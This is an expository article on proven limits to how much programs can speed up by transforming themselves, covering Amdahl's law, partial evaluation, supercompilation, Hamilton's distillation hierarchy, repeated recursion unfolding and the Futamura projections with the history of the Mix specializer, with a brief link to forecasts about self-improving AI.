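# Formal limits on how much a program can speed up by transforming itself

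## What it means for a program to speed itself up

A computer program is text that other programs can read and turn into a new version, as compilers do whenever a programmer builds an application. A program can also process its own text, so one that speeds up programs can be applied to itself. Computer scientists have studied this since the 1970s, and in several cases they have proved upper limits on the speedup. Those limits are relevant to forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI), who disagree about whether AI systems that improve their own software will soon level off or keep accelerating.

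### Programs that read programs

A program turns an input into an output by following a list of instructions. The pairing of inputs with outputs is the function the program computes. Many different programs can compute the same function, some far more slowly than others, so it is possible to speed up a program without changing the function it computes.

An interpreter is a program that takes another program and its data as inputs and carries out that program's instructions one at a time. A compiler takes only the program, before any data arrives, and produces a second program, usually in the machine's native instructions, which runs by itself. An interpreter has to work out what an instruction means each time it reaches it, which takes time. UT Austin's *Partial Evaluation* gives a rule of thumb that an interpreted program takes ten times as long as its compiled equivalent.

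A program transformer is a program that takes a program as input and produces another program as output. A compiler is a transformer, but an interpreter is not, because it outputs the result of running the program. A transformation is meaning-preserving if the output program computes the same function as the input program. Programmers normally insist on this, since a faster payroll program is no improvement if it calculates the wrong wages. A specializer is also a transformer. It takes a program and part of that program's input, and produces a version of the program for that part. It can also take its own text as the input program.

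Running a transformer on its own text, called self-application, usually causes no trouble because the copy that runs is separate from the copy that serves as input, which is ordinary data. *The Genesis of Mix* (Sestoft and Søndergaard, 2024), a history of an early self-applied specializer, gives the example of using a text editor to edit its own text. It also traces the practice back to Corrado Böhm's 1952 doctoral thesis, which presented a compiler written in the language it compiled. A program can also obtain its own text without reading it from a file. This follows from the recursion theorem, a standard result about Turing machines (the idealized computers that Alan Turing described in 1936), which the University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem* summarizes in one line: "Every Turing machine can obtain its own description."

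Sestoft and Søndergaard use a small program M to show why running a program on its own text need not lead to a paradox. Given a program P, M runs P on P's own text, then outputs 1 if the result is 0 and outputs 0 otherwise. Suppose M is run on its own text. If this produced an output, the output would have to be 0 exactly when it was 1. But there is no contradiction, because running M on M begins by running M on M again, and so on without end, so it never produces an output.

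A close relative of M does yield a contradiction, which establishes the best-known limit on what programs can determine about programs. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the run will ever stop. Strachey (1965), in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, supposed that a checker could always answer this correctly, then described a program that consults the checker about itself and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". Either answer is wrong, and this time running forever doesn't avoid the contradiction, because the checker is supposed to answer every time. So no such checker exists. Textbooks usually credit the result to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that neither the problem nor this proof is in it. They find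 the first clear statements in books by Stephen Kleene (1952) and Martin Davis (1958), but still think Turing deserves qualified credit, since he proved the same result for an equivalent problem, whether a program will ever print a given symbol. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not checkers that settle many programs and give no answer for the rest. Practical transformers have to rely on such partial checkers. A compiler could safely delete the code after a loop if it knew the loop never ended, but in general it can't tell, so it leaves the code in.

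### Three meanings of "faster"

People who say a program has made itself faster may mean that the programs it produces run faster, that the program itself finishes sooner, or that it finds better improvements than it used to. Any one of these can easily happen without the others.

Suppose a toy transformer named Trim deletes any instruction whose result nothing else uses, and repeats this until no such instruction is left. A payroll program takes 100 seconds to run. Trim processes its text in 10 seconds and produces a version that runs in 90. Suppose also that Trim itself was carelessly written, and spends a fifth of its running time on instructions whose results are never used. Running Trim on its own text deletes those instructions, and the new version, Trim 2, processes the payroll program in 8 seconds.

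So both the output program and the transformer are faster. But the payroll program that Trim 2 produces still takes 90 seconds, because Trim 2 computes the same function as the original Trim and therefore outputs exactly the same text. Another round gains nothing, because Trim 2 contains no useless instructions and running it on itself returns it unchanged.

A more sophisticated transformer would have the same limit, because the improvements a transformer finds are part of the function it computes, and a meaning-preserving transformation doesn't change that function. Applying the transformer's rules to their own text therefore cannot add a rule. For Trim to get better at its job, something has to change what it computes, and that change would not be meaning-preserving.

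A transformer's speed can improve the quality of its output in one way. Some transformers search through candidate programs for an hour and return the best one they have found. If such a transformer runs twice as fast, it can examine twice as many candidates in that hour, and one of the extra candidates may be better. Its output therefore depends on its own running time, contrary to the assumption in the argument about Trim. But if the search has already covered the most promising candidates, doubling the number examined may not produce a better program.

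### Constant factors and growth rates

Some gains divide the running time by the same number whatever the size of the input. Others, called asymptotic gains, change how the running time grows as the input grows.

The usual example is sorting a list. A simple method takes a number of steps proportional to n², where n is the length of the list, and a better one takes a number proportional to n log n. The value of log n is roughly the number of times n can be halved before it reaches 1, so it is about 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million. The table compares halving the time of the n² program with replacing that program with the n log n one, assuming the two methods take exactly n² and n log n steps.

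| Program | Steps at n = 1,000 | Steps at n = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n² | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| n², time halved | 500,000 | 500,000,000,000 |
| n log n | about 10,000 | about 20,000,000 |

Halving the number of steps speeds the program up by a factor of 2 at both input sizes. Switching to the n log n method speeds it up by a factor of 100 for a thousand items and about 50,000 for a million. On a machine that does a billion steps a second, the original program takes 17 minutes to process a million items, the version with half the steps takes a little over 8 minutes, and the n log n program takes a fiftieth of a second.

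Real timings follow the same pattern. Princeton's *Analysis of Algorithms* reports that insertion sort, an n² method, took 5.6 seconds to sort 40,000 random numbers and 23 seconds to sort 80,000, so doubling the list roughly quadrupled the time. Merge sort, an n log n method, sorted 20 million numbers in 17.5 seconds. At its measured rate of growth, insertion sort would have needed more than two weeks for that list, and a transformer that halved its running time would have cut this to about eight days.

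Constant factors can matter on small inputs. Merge sort does more copying than insertion sort and can be slower on short lists, as Chemeketa Community College's *Merge Sort Compared* notes. But the algorithm whose running time grows more slowly tends to become faster at a fairly small input size. OpenDSA's *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?* compares an n² program on a computer ten times faster with an n log n program on the old computer, and the n log n program is faster for every n above 58. In the same hour, the new computer lets the n² program handle an input only about 3.16 times as large, the square root of ten. It therefore matters a great deal whether a given transformer can improve a program's growth rate or only its constant factor, and a percentage speedup on a benchmark of fixed size will not show which.

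### Levelling off and compounding

If a program becomes faster by transforming itself, it can transform itself again. The result after many rounds depends on how each round's gain relates to the earlier gains.

Suppose the first round makes a program 10% faster, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, with each gain half the previous one. The speedups multiply, so after three rounds the program runs at 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025, or about 1.18, times its original speed. The total is about 1.21 after ten rounds and still about 1.21 after a thousand. The process approaches a fixed point, where another round of self-application changes nothing. Trim reached its fixed point in one round, whereas this sequence only gets closer to one, but the difference is negligible in practice.

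Now suppose that every round makes the program 10% faster. After ten rounds it runs 1.1^10, or about 2.59, times as fast as the original, and further rounds would keep increasing its speed without limit. The first round adds a tenth of the original speed, while the tenth adds nearly a quarter of it, because it works on a program that earlier rounds have improved. Growth is called compounding when each round's gain increases what later rounds can gain.

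Shrinking gains do not by themselves prove that a ceiling exists. If the first round gains 10%, the second a half of that, the third a third of it, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total speedup grows without limit, although it takes a million rounds to reach a factor of about 4.2. After only two rounds, with gains of 10% and 5%, an observer could not tell this sequence from one in which each gain is half the previous one and the total levels off at about 1.21.

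One common reason for gains to shrink is plain arithmetic. Suppose an improvement applies to a fraction f of a program's running time and makes that part S times faster. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the overall gain as

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

As S grows without limit, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − f) but never exceeds it. If f is 0.9, the limit is 10. Making that part of the program ten times faster speeds up the whole program 5.3 times, and the untouched tenth of the original work then takes more than half of the remaining time. A second tenfold improvement to the same part therefore speeds up the whole program by a further factor of only 1.7, and a third adds 8%.

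The law is named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in words, about machines with many processors. Amdahl (1967) estimated that data-management housekeeping took up 40% of executed instructions, and that a dedicated machine might at best cut this by somewhat more than half. Because the housekeeping had to run sequentially, it alone would limit any parallel machine to five to seven times the sequential rate.

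Twenty years later, a group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics programs on 1,024 processors and got speedups of between 1,016 and 1,021. The sequential part of these programs was 0.4 to 0.8% of the work, so Amdahl's formula would limit the speedup to roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson (1988) explained the gap in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*. The formula assumes a job of fixed size, but people usually give a bigger machine a bigger job. At Sandia, the parallel part of the work grew with the number of processors while the sequential part hardly grew, so the sequential share shrank. Both calculations are correct, but Amdahl's measures how much faster a given job finishes, while Gustafson's measures how much more work fits into the same time.

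The limit on how much a program can speed itself up is fixed only if the fraction f is fixed. If some part of the work can't be sped up in any round, the time it takes limits the overall speedup, however much the other parts improve. If a later round does speed up that part, the limit rises.

An AI system that rewrites its own software might be in either position. Perhaps each round uses up the easiest improvements to find and leaves the same bottlenecks in place, so the total speedup approaches something like 1.21. Or perhaps each round produces a system that can find improvements its predecessor could not, so every round continues to add 10%.

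## How much a meaning-preserving transformation can gain

Specializers are a good place to look for a limit on speedup, because it is easy to list which steps they remove. Specialization is also called partial evaluation, and its output is called the residual program. Jones, Gomard and Sestoft (1993) note in *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation* that the residual program is often much faster than the original, because the specializer has already done the work that depends only on the known input.

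### Carrying out the steps that depend on known input

The usual teaching example raises a number x to the power n by repeated multiplication:

```
power(x, n) = if n = 0 then 1
              else x * power(x, n - 1)
```

Suppose n is 5 and x will arrive later. The specializer first marks every step that depends only on n. These are the test of whether n is 0, the subtraction n − 1 and the repeated call. The multiplication needs x, so it stays unmarked. The specializer then carries out the marked steps. Since 5 is not 0, it takes the second branch, which leaves x * power(x, 4). It treats power(x, 4) in the same way, and continues down to power(x, 0), which is 1. The steps it could not carry out make up the residual program:

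```
power5(x) = x * (x * (x * (x * (x * 1))))
```

If each test, subtraction, multiplication and function call counts as one step, the original program takes 22 steps to compute a fifth power and the residual program takes 6, so the residual program is about 3.7 times as fast. *Logic program specialisation through partial deduction* points out, using the same example, that the residual program can compute the fifth power of any number but not other powers.

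The specializer does not find the faster way to compute a fifth power, which is to square x, square the result and multiply by x. This takes only three multiplications. For the thousandth power, the same method takes 14 multiplications, while the residual program would need a thousand. A specializer either carries out the original program's steps or copies them, so the residual program still multiplies by x one factor at a time, as the original does.

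The gain also depends on which input is known. Suppose x is 2 and n will arrive later. Every test and subtraction depends on n, so all of them are left until run time, and the residual program is the same loop with 2 in place of x, which saves almost nothing. Without n, the specializer could also unfold the chain power(2, n), power(2, n − 1), power(2, n − 2) forever. To avoid this, when it reaches a call of a form it has already handled, it inserts a call to the version it has already made.

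### Why the factor is constant

*Schlegel Diagram and Optimizable Immediate Snapshot Protocol* (2017), a distributed computing paper that uses specialization, remarks in an appendix that the technique rarely improves a program's complexity and in most cases gains only a constant factor. This remark is backed by a theorem that, once the known input is fixed, a specializer gives at most a linear speedup, meaning that some constant limits the gain however large the remaining input grows. *A positive supercompiler* (Sørensen, Glück and Jones, 1996) credits a result of this kind for partial evaluation to Andersen and Gomard (1992).

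Any run of the original program mixes known steps, which depend only on the known input, with waiting steps, which need the rest of the input. The specializer carries out the known steps in advance and copies the waiting steps into the residual program, which performs them in the original order. To get from one waiting step to the next, the specializer has to work through all the known steps between them. If it finishes, it has worked through a finite number of these stretches, each of finite length, so there is a longest one, of length k. The residual program may repeat a loop a million times, but each time it passes through the same few stretches, none longer than k.

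So for every step that the residual program takes, the original takes that step and at most k more. If T is the residual program's running time, then

original running time ≤ (k + 1) × T + k

where the last k allows for one extra stretch at the beginning or end of the run. The number k depends on the program and on the known input. It does not depend on the remaining input, because the specializer finished before that input arrived.

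The assumption that the specializer finishes is essential. For example, a loop might read a file line by line and count the lines, starting from 0. Each value of the counter depends only on the known starting value, so a specializer that treats the counter as known could produce separate versions of the loop for counts 0, 1, 2 and so on, and never stop. Practical specializers avoid this by treating the counter as unknown. The additions then stay in the residual program, which runs a little slower than it might have.

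The argument also assumes that the transformation keeps every waiting step. *Fast Partial Evaluation of Pattern Matching in Strings* (Ager, Danvy and Rohde, 2004) requires that its specializer not delete, duplicate or reorder operations on the unknown input. A transformer that is free to delete or merge such operations can do better. For example, a program that goes through a list of n items, adding up the whole list at each item and ignoring the total, takes about n² steps. Deleting the useless additions leaves about n. Jones (2012), in *Superlinear speedup (Work in Progress)*, notes that a generalized form of compilers' usual search for useless code can produce such gains. He names two sources of superlinear speedup, computations whose results are not needed and computations that the program repeats.

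*Cost-Augmented Narrowing-Driven Specialization* (Vidal, 2002) complains that researchers had long done more to prove that transformers preserve meaning than to find out how much they gain. Its specializer attaches a cost to each piece of code it produces, which counts function calls, case distinctions and memory use. Comparing a loop's costs before and after specialization then estimates the overall speedup. The argument above supports this method, since a long run spends nearly all its time in loops, and the constant is roughly the ratio of the old cost of one iteration to the new cost.

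### A constant that grows with the pattern

A constant factor can be large. In the best-known case, searching a text for a pattern, the constant increases with the length of the pattern.

The naive method lines the pattern up with the start of the text and compares symbol by symbol. At the first mismatch it moves the pattern one place to the right and starts again from the pattern's first symbol. Sørensen and colleagues work through the pattern AAB with a text that begins AAA. The two A's match and the B fails against the third A. The naive method then moves the pattern one place and compares its two A's with the second and third symbols of the text, although the earlier comparisons have shown that both are A's. A better program would go straight to comparing the B with the fourth symbol. In 1977 Donald Knuth, James Morris and Vaughan Pratt published a method that does this for any pattern.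 It first builds a table from the pattern, showing where to resume after each possible mismatch, and then reads the text once from left to right.

Because the table depends only on the pattern, a specializer given the naive program and a fixed pattern can, in principle, work out all the resumption points in advance and build them into the residual program. The saving is easy to calculate for a bad case, in which the pattern is a run of A's ending in a single B and the text is a million A's.

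| Length of pattern | Comparisons, naive | Comparisons, specialized | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | about 10 million | about 2 million | 5 |
| 1,000 | about 1 billion | about 2 million | 500 |

The speedup is half the length of the pattern. Doubling the length of the text doubles both counts and leaves the speedup unchanged, so for any given pattern the speedup is linear, as the theorem requires.

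Sørensen and colleagues express the difference by the order in which the pattern and a constant c are chosen. For the naive program, each pattern has its own c such that searching a text of length n takes at most c × n steps. For the Knuth–Morris–Pratt program, a single c works for every pattern. The two programs therefore have the same growth rate when the pattern is fixed and only the text grows. If the pattern grows too, the transformation turns a program that takes time proportional to the product of the two lengths into one that takes time proportional to the length of the text. Jones still counts this as a linear speedup, with a constant that can be proportional to the pattern's length.

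Simple specializers do not get this result from the naive program. When a comparison succeeds, they keep no record of which symbol the text must have contained, because the text is unknown input. In 1989, Charles Consel and Olivier Danvy solved this problem by rewriting the naive matcher by hand so that it backtracks after a mismatch using only the pattern. The specializer can then do the backtracking in advance for each pattern, but part of the insight came from the people who rewrote the matcher.

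Specialization also takes time. Building Knuth, Morris and Pratt's table takes time proportional to the pattern's length, but specializers took longer than that to produce the equivalent program, because they redid the backtracking from scratch for every position in the pattern. This problem stayed open for 15 years, until Ager and colleagues solved it by rewriting the matcher again to build each position's answer from the answers for shorter stretches, and by having the specializer store those answers. For a single search of a short text, specializing may still take more time than the faster search saves.

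Another way to get around a weak specializer is to give it an interpreter along with the program p that needs speeding up. The bound then limits the residual program's speedup over the interpreter running p, but not its speedup over p itself. The interpreter may already run p by a better method than p's text describes, for instance by storing the result of every function call and reusing it when the same call recurs. *Big-step and small-step Horn clause derivations applied to operational semantics* (2026) repeats Jones's observation that specializing an interpreter can for this reason give a non-linear speedup over p. Sørensen and colleagues report that Robert Glück and Jesper Jørgensen obtained Knuth–Morris–Pratt matchers this way in 1994, from an interpreter that keeps track of what each comparison has established. The interpreter's author supplies the better method, and the specializer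 removes the overhead of interpreting.

### Rules that cannot change the growth rate

The bound on specializers comes from analyzing how one kind of transformer works. Another type of theorem starts from the rewriting rules and concerns what any transformer could achieve with them, however it chooses which rules to apply.

The lambda calculus is a minimal programming language in which everything is a function, and it forms the core of languages such as Haskell and OCaml. Its main rule replaces a function call with the function's body, substituting the argument for the parameter. If double(x) is defined as x + x, then double(7) becomes 7 + 7. In the call-by-value version, which matches how most languages work, the rule applies only if the argument is a value, meaning it needs no further computation. Because the rule preserves meaning, one can also apply it in reverse, and anywhere in the program,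 including inside functions that have not yet run. Two programs are equal in the calculus if a series of these rewrites can turn one into the other.

Sands, Gustavsson and Moran (2002), in *Lambda Calculi and Linear Speedups*, proved that these equations cannot speed up or slow down a program by more than a constant factor. Roughly, this is because the rule can copy or merge only finished values, which have no work left to save. Suppose f(3) takes an hour to compute and a program contains f(3) + f(3). Rewriting this as double(f(3)) would save an hour, since f(3) would be computed once and then added to itself. But the rule does not allow this rewrite, because f(3) is not yet a value.

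The theorem holds for any choice of rewrites. Even a transformer that had unlimited time and searched every finite chain of them would find only programs whose speed is within some constant factor of the original's. A better search therefore cannot get past this limit, though a new rule might. The theorem does not cover rewrites that rely on facts about arithmetic or lists, or rewrites that merge repeated computations.

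Sands and colleagues proved the same limit for call-by-need, in which a program computes an argument only when it first needs it and then stores the result. The limit does not hold for call-by-name, in which the program doesn't store the result and so recomputes the argument at every use. There, a single rewrite can change the growth rate of a program's running time.

Suppose a function goes through a list of n items that is already in memory. At each item it uses a number x, then passes id(x) to the next item, where id returns its argument unchanged. Call-by-name does not compute id(x) when it is passed on, so nested calls accumulate. The second item receives id(x), the third receives id(id(x)), and the hundredth receives x inside 99 calls. A list of 100 items needs 4,950 calls of id, and the total grows as n². Replacing id(x) with x in the program's text is one application of the rule,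 and it removes all of these calls, leaving a program that takes time proportional to n. Under call-by-value, the same rewrite saves one call per item, which is a constant factor.

A bound of this kind therefore depends on both the transformer and how the language evaluates arguments. Call-by-name is mostly of theoretical interest, since practical languages that delay evaluating arguments also store the results, but a later theorem concerns a call-by-name language.

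### Supercompilation

Supercompilation is a stronger technique that Valentin Turchin conceived in the early 1970s. It runs a program on an input that is partly or wholly unknown. When a test depends on something unknown, the supercompiler follows both branches and records what the outcome implies in each. Sørensen and colleagues describe a simplified version that records positive facts, such as "this symbol is an A", but not negative ones, such as "this symbol is not a B".

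With that record, the supercompiler turns the naive matcher for AAB into nearly the Knuth–Morris–Pratt program, without anyone having to rewrite the matcher first. A few needless tests remain because the supercompiler doesn't record which symbol a failed comparison rules out, but they add at most a constant amount of work per symbol.

Supercompilation also combines passes over data. If one function removes every *a* from a list and another removes every *b*, running one after the other builds an intermediate list that only the second function reads. Supercompilation, like the narrower technique of deforestation, produces a single function that removes both letters in one pass.

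Morten Heine Sørensen proved in 1994 that deforestation and positive supercompilation speed up a program by at most a constant factor, which may depend on the expression the transformer starts from, so they do not change the growth rate of its running time. The reason is similar to the one for specializers. A supercompiler stops by folding. When it reaches an expression it has met before, up to a renaming of variables, it writes a call back to the earlier one. Each loop in the new program therefore corresponds to a fixed stretch of the old program's work, and the supercompiler can have removed only a fixed number of steps from that stretch. Jones places classical compiler optimizations in the same category, so on his account much of the automatic program transformation of the twentieth century was limited to constant-factor speedups.

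Researchers already had methods that did better, but only with human help. Jones says they all seem to need a "Eureka step", in which the transformer uses an essential property of the problem, such as the associativity of addition. Those steps proved very hard to automate.

### Distillation and the reversed list

The standard test for going further is a slow program for reversing a list. It takes off the first item, reverses the rest, and appends the first item to the end. Each append goes through the whole reversed list to reach its end. For a list of 1,000 items, the appends take 499,500 steps in total, and for a list of n items the total grows as n². A faster program moves items one at a time from the front of the old list to the front of a new one, which takes about n steps.

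The Eureka step in the usual derivation of the second program from the first is the associativity of append, which means that joining a to b and then adding c gives the same list as joining a to the result of joining b and c. A supercompiler cannot use this law, and it does not speed up the clumsy first program.

In 2007 Geoff Hamilton of Dublin City University published a technique called distillation, which makes the improvement automatically, without being given the law. A supercompiler looks for repeated expressions, whereas distillation first supercompiles each expression into a tree that describes how the computation will proceed, then looks for repeated trees. Two expressions can look different but have trees of the same shape, so distillation finds repetitions that a supercompiler misses.

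*The Next 700 Program Transformers* (Hamilton, 2021) works through the list example. Between one call of the reversing function and the next, the transformer reaches an expression with two nested appends, which would go through the same list twice. Supercompiling that expression merges the two passes into one. Alone, this is a constant-factor gain, but it recurs at every call of the reversing function. There are n calls, and each saves up to n steps because the saved pass is as long as the list, so the running time drops from order n² to order n.

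Jones reports that distillation also sped up the textbook program for Fibonacci numbers from exponential to linear time. The textbook program is slow because it computes each number by computing the two before it from scratch. While working with Hamilton on what makes distillation succeed, Jones found that even simple programs with loops and variables but no nested function calls allow such gains. His example adds up the factorials 1! + 2! + … + n!. The natural program computes each factorial from scratch and takes about n² steps, but about n steps are enough because each factorial is the previous one times the next number. In 2012 he thought it was still unclear which programs distillation could speed up so much, and why.

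### A hierarchy of transformers

Distillation runs a supercompiler as one of its parts. Hamilton's 2021 paper extends this construction to a hierarchy of transformers, each of which runs the one below it. Level 0 leaves the program as it is, level 1 is roughly positive supercompilation, and level 2 is roughly distillation. When the transformer at level k + 1 meets a function call, it runs the level k transformer on the expression and compares the resulting tree with the earlier ones. If the tree matches an earlier one, the transformer writes a call back to that one. If an earlier tree is embedded in the new one, the process might go on forever, so the transformer replaces the parts that differ with variables and continues from there. Hamilton proves that the transformer at every level eventually stops.

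He also gives a bound for each level. If the transformer does not merge repeated subexpressions, the largest possible speedup at level k, for an input of size n, is of order

n^(k−1)

At level 1 this is n⁰, a constant, which is Sørensen's result. At level 2 it is n, which the reversed list attains. At level 3 it would be n², enough to reduce an n³ program to n.

The proof goes up one level at a time. At level 1, the transformer can remove only a constant number of steps between two successive calls of a function. At the next level, two successive calls are separated by a constant number of calls to functions already handled at the lower level. Removing one of those calls can save its entire running time, which may grow with n. Each level therefore adds at most one factor of n.

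The published proof is only a few sentences long, and there is a complication in how steps are counted. Hamilton's language is call-by-name, where, as Sands and colleagues showed, a single rewrite can change the growth rate. His level 1 bound comes from Sørensen, whose later paper with Glück and Jones counts steps on the assumption that a program computes each argument at most once. It is therefore safest to read the hierarchy's bounds with that way of counting. Under strict call-by-name counting, an example like the piled-up id(x) seems to be a problem for the level 1 bound.

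Merging repeated subexpressions makes much larger gains possible. Hamilton proves that an exponential speedup can occur only if the transformer does this, because such a speedup requires a reduction in the number of recursive calls, and the only way to reduce it is to recognize that some of them are the same. His example is a function f of two arguments:

```
f(0, y)     = y
f(x + 1, y) = f( f(x, x), f(x, x) )
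```

Starting from f(n, n), each level of recursion computes f(x, x) twice, so the work doubles at each step. When n is 20, the program makes over three million calls. A level 1 transformer that detects the two identical expressions produces a program that needs only 41 calls. So a low level of the hierarchy can produce a large gain if the original program repeats enough work. Hamilton says he has seen this in very few useful programs, because a programmer would be unlikely to write something so wasteful when a much better solution exists. The Fibonacci program is a partial exception, though people mostly write it to teach recursion.

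### What the higher levels are worth

The hierarchy has no top level, and the bound on speedup rises with each level. In theory, this is the closest the field comes to an unbounded speedup. But Hamilton reports that levels above 2 bring little improvement in practice, because programmers are unlikely to write programs that could be sped up by more than order n. He bases this on experience and gives no benchmark. His claim is plausible for handwritten code, but code generated by other programs can be wasteful in ways that no person would choose, so the higher levels might speed it up more.

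Even level 2 is hard to use. In *The Long Way to Deforestation (Technical Report)*, Chen and Parreaux (2024) list distillation among many techniques that they think all have at least one serious defect. Many of these techniques expand function calls inside one another until a pattern recurs. When a function calls itself in several places, the number of paths to expand can grow exponentially, and the transformer must compare each new expression with all the earlier ones on its path. Compile times become impractical, and the output can be so large that it defeats the purpose. No major compiler uses this approach. None of the general deforestation tools that Chen and Parreaux tried could handle all of their basic examples, and many crashed or silently produced incorrect programs.

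Their own alternative gives up some power in exchange for speed. It uses a form of type inference to find where one function builds a data structure that another immediately takes apart, and fuses the two. On 38 standard test programs, the average speedup was 8.2%. Seventeen programs improved noticeably, by 16.6% on average, two became slightly slower, and the rest hardly changed. The compiled code grew to about 1.8 times its original size. An established technique in the main Haskell compiler gained 6.5% on average. A practical optimizer thus gains a few percent on ordinary programs, far less than the factor of n that distillation can achieve on a reversed list.

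Does the endless hierarchy at least show that gains can compound? It does rule out one simple argument against compounding, that all automatic meaning-preserving transformers must be stuck with constant factors. It also shows that no power of n is the limit for every level at once. But these are upper bounds, and a higher upper bound at level 3 does not mean that level 3 finds anything. Any program that reverses a list has to handle each of the n items, so once distillation has produced the n-step version, no level can improve its growth rate again. (For some functions there is no fastest program, so this cannot be said of every task.)

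Applying a transformer to itself also doesn't produce one of a higher level. Like the toy transformer Trim, the level 2 transformer can at best turn itself into a faster version that finds the same improvements. Level 3 exists because Hamilton wrote a definition that covers all levels. Someone could implement that definition as a single program with the level k as a setting. Raising k would then take no further ingenuity, but it would increase the running time, since each level runs the one below it at every function call. Speeding up the transformer might conceivably save enough time to run the next level, which would be a kind of compounding. But this would help only if the next level produced gains that the previous one didn't, and Hamilton mostly found none beyond level 2.

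### Doubling a recursion

There is a transformation in which each round really does build on the one before. Thom Frühwirth of Ulm University calls it repeated recursion unfolding, and his example is a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N by adding N to the sum of the numbers up to N − 1:

sum(N) = N + sum(N − 1)

Substituting the rule into itself and simplifying gives a rule that does two steps at once:

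sum(N) = 2N − 1 + sum(N − 2)

Substituting this new rule into itself gives one that does four steps:

sum(N) = 4N − 6 + sum(N − 4)

Each round adds a rule that does twice as many steps at once as the previous rule, so a rule that does four steps is followed by one that does eight. Each rule takes about as long to apply as the original, so each round doubles the speed as long as the sum is large enough to use the new rule. The program keeps all the rules and always applies the biggest one that fits. For N = 50, it does 32 steps at once, which leaves 18, then 16 at once, which leaves 2, and then a single step, so three rule applications replace 49.

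Each doubling gains only a constant factor, but the total speedup is superlinear because the number of doublings increases with N. The first version of the method, in *Repeated Recursion Unfolding for Super-Linear Speedup within Bounds* (Frühwirth, 2020), required choosing the largest N in advance, and the speedup was superlinear only up to that limit. Within it, the clumsy list reversal went from n² to n steps and ran faster than the hand-optimized reversal built into Prolog, the language underlying the system. In the later version, in *Runtime Repeated Recursion Unfolding in CHR* (Frühwirth, 2024), the program creates the rules at runtime, after it receives N, which removes the fixed limit. A specializer that finishes before the input arrives cannot make the number of rounds depend on that input.

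The doubling stops after about log₂ N rounds, when a rule would cover more steps than the recursion has left. The speedup also depends on simplifying the new rule in each round. Without simplification, a rule that covers four steps of a summation would contain four additions, and the program would do nearly the same work in larger pieces. Frühwirth proves that the speedup is superlinear when the running time of the unfolded rules meets certain conditions, and he measured speedups of several orders of magnitude on summation, list reversal and sorting. He worked out a different simplification by hand for each problem, and the program needs it before it starts to run.

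## Applying a specializer to itself

Because a specializer is a program with two inputs, one copy can specialize another. In theory, this can produce a compiler, and then a program that makes compilers. Researchers took more than a decade to make this work.

### Three projections from one equation

Let mix be a specializer and p a program with two inputs, of which s is known now and d will arrive later. The definition of a specializer is

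```
residual    = mix(p, s)
residual(d) = p(s, d)
```

This holds for every p, so p can be an interpreter, or mix itself. The results are called the Futamura projections, after Yoshihiko Futamura, who published the first two in 1971.

An interpreter fits the equation because its two inputs are a source program and that program's data. Specializing the interpreter to one source program gives the first projection:

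```
target    = mix(interp, source)
target(d) = interp(source, d)
```

Given an interpreter and a source program, mix compiles the source program into a target program that does the same thing, written in the language the interpreter was written in. Suppose the source program is "double the number, then add 3". On every run, the interpreter fetches the first instruction, compares it with the instructions it can handle, doubles the number, and goes back for the next instruction. The fetching and comparing depend only on the source program, so mix does them in advance. The target program only has to compute 2d + 3 for an input d, so it runs faster than the interpreted source program.

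For the second projection, p is mix itself and the known input is the interpreter:

```
compiler         = mix(mix, interp)
compiler(source) = mix(interp, source) = target
```

The outer mix runs and takes the text of the inner one as input. The output is a compiler, a program that takes a source program and returns its target program. The target program has the same text as before, so it runs no faster. Compiling gets faster because the work that depends only on the interpreter no longer has to be repeated for each source program.

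For the third projection, the known input is mix as well:

```
cogen         = mix(mix, mix)
cogen(interp) = mix(mix, interp) = compiler
```

This program, cogen, is a compiler generator. It takes an interpreter for any language and returns the same compiler that the second projection gives, so the only speedup is in generating the compiler.

The last equation holds for any program in the place of interp. Putting mix there gives

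```
cogen(mix) = mix(mix, mix) = cogen
```

The compiler generator reproduces its own text when given mix, the specializer that produced it. A fourth round adds nothing because the program being specialized and its known input are both mix already. Repeating the step returns the same text each time, so the process reaches a fixed point after three rounds.

Futamura wrote down the third projection in an internal report in 1973. According to Sestoft and Søndergaard, Valentin Turchin, the inventor of supercompilation, and a Swedish group each described all three projections later in the 1970s, apparently without knowing of Futamura's report. Nobody could make self-application work. The Swedish group saw how useful cogen would be and wrote one by hand.

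### How Mix was made to work

The defining equation sets no requirement on speed, and Sestoft (1985), in *The Structure of a Self-Applicable Partial Evaluator*, points out that even a useless specializer satisfies it. Given a function f(x, y) and the known value a for x, the specializer can return all of f plus one new line, g(y) = f(a, y). All three projections still hold, but every "target program" is the interpreter with the source program attached, and runs at the interpreter's speed.

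In November 1983 Neil Jones, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, and Harald Søndergaard, then a teaching assistant, decided to build a better specializer, which they called Mix. Jones expected to have it working by mid-January, in time to show it at a conference. It still didn't work when Peter Sestoft, an undergraduate, joined a few months later.

Function calls made self-application difficult. When a specializer reaches a call, it can either unfold it, continuing into the function's body, or leave it in the residual program. It produces trivial output if it unfolds too little and never stops if it unfolds too much. The early versions of Mix made this choice during specialization, using increasingly complicated rules, but every rule failed when the group applied Mix to itself. One experiment filled the remaining 20 megabytes of the department's disk.

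The language was also a problem, because Mix had to be written in the same language it processed. That language had to be simple enough for Mix to process and rich enough to write Mix in. The first version of the language had no named functions, and a program could use only one parameter at a time. In the summer of 1984 the group switched to a small subset of Lisp with named functions and any number of parameters, which made experiments much faster.

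The breakthrough came later that year, when they stopped making decisions during specialization and added a separate step before it. This step marked each operation in the program as one to carry out during specialization or one to leave in the residual program. By October 1984 Mix could generate compilers of a manageable size.

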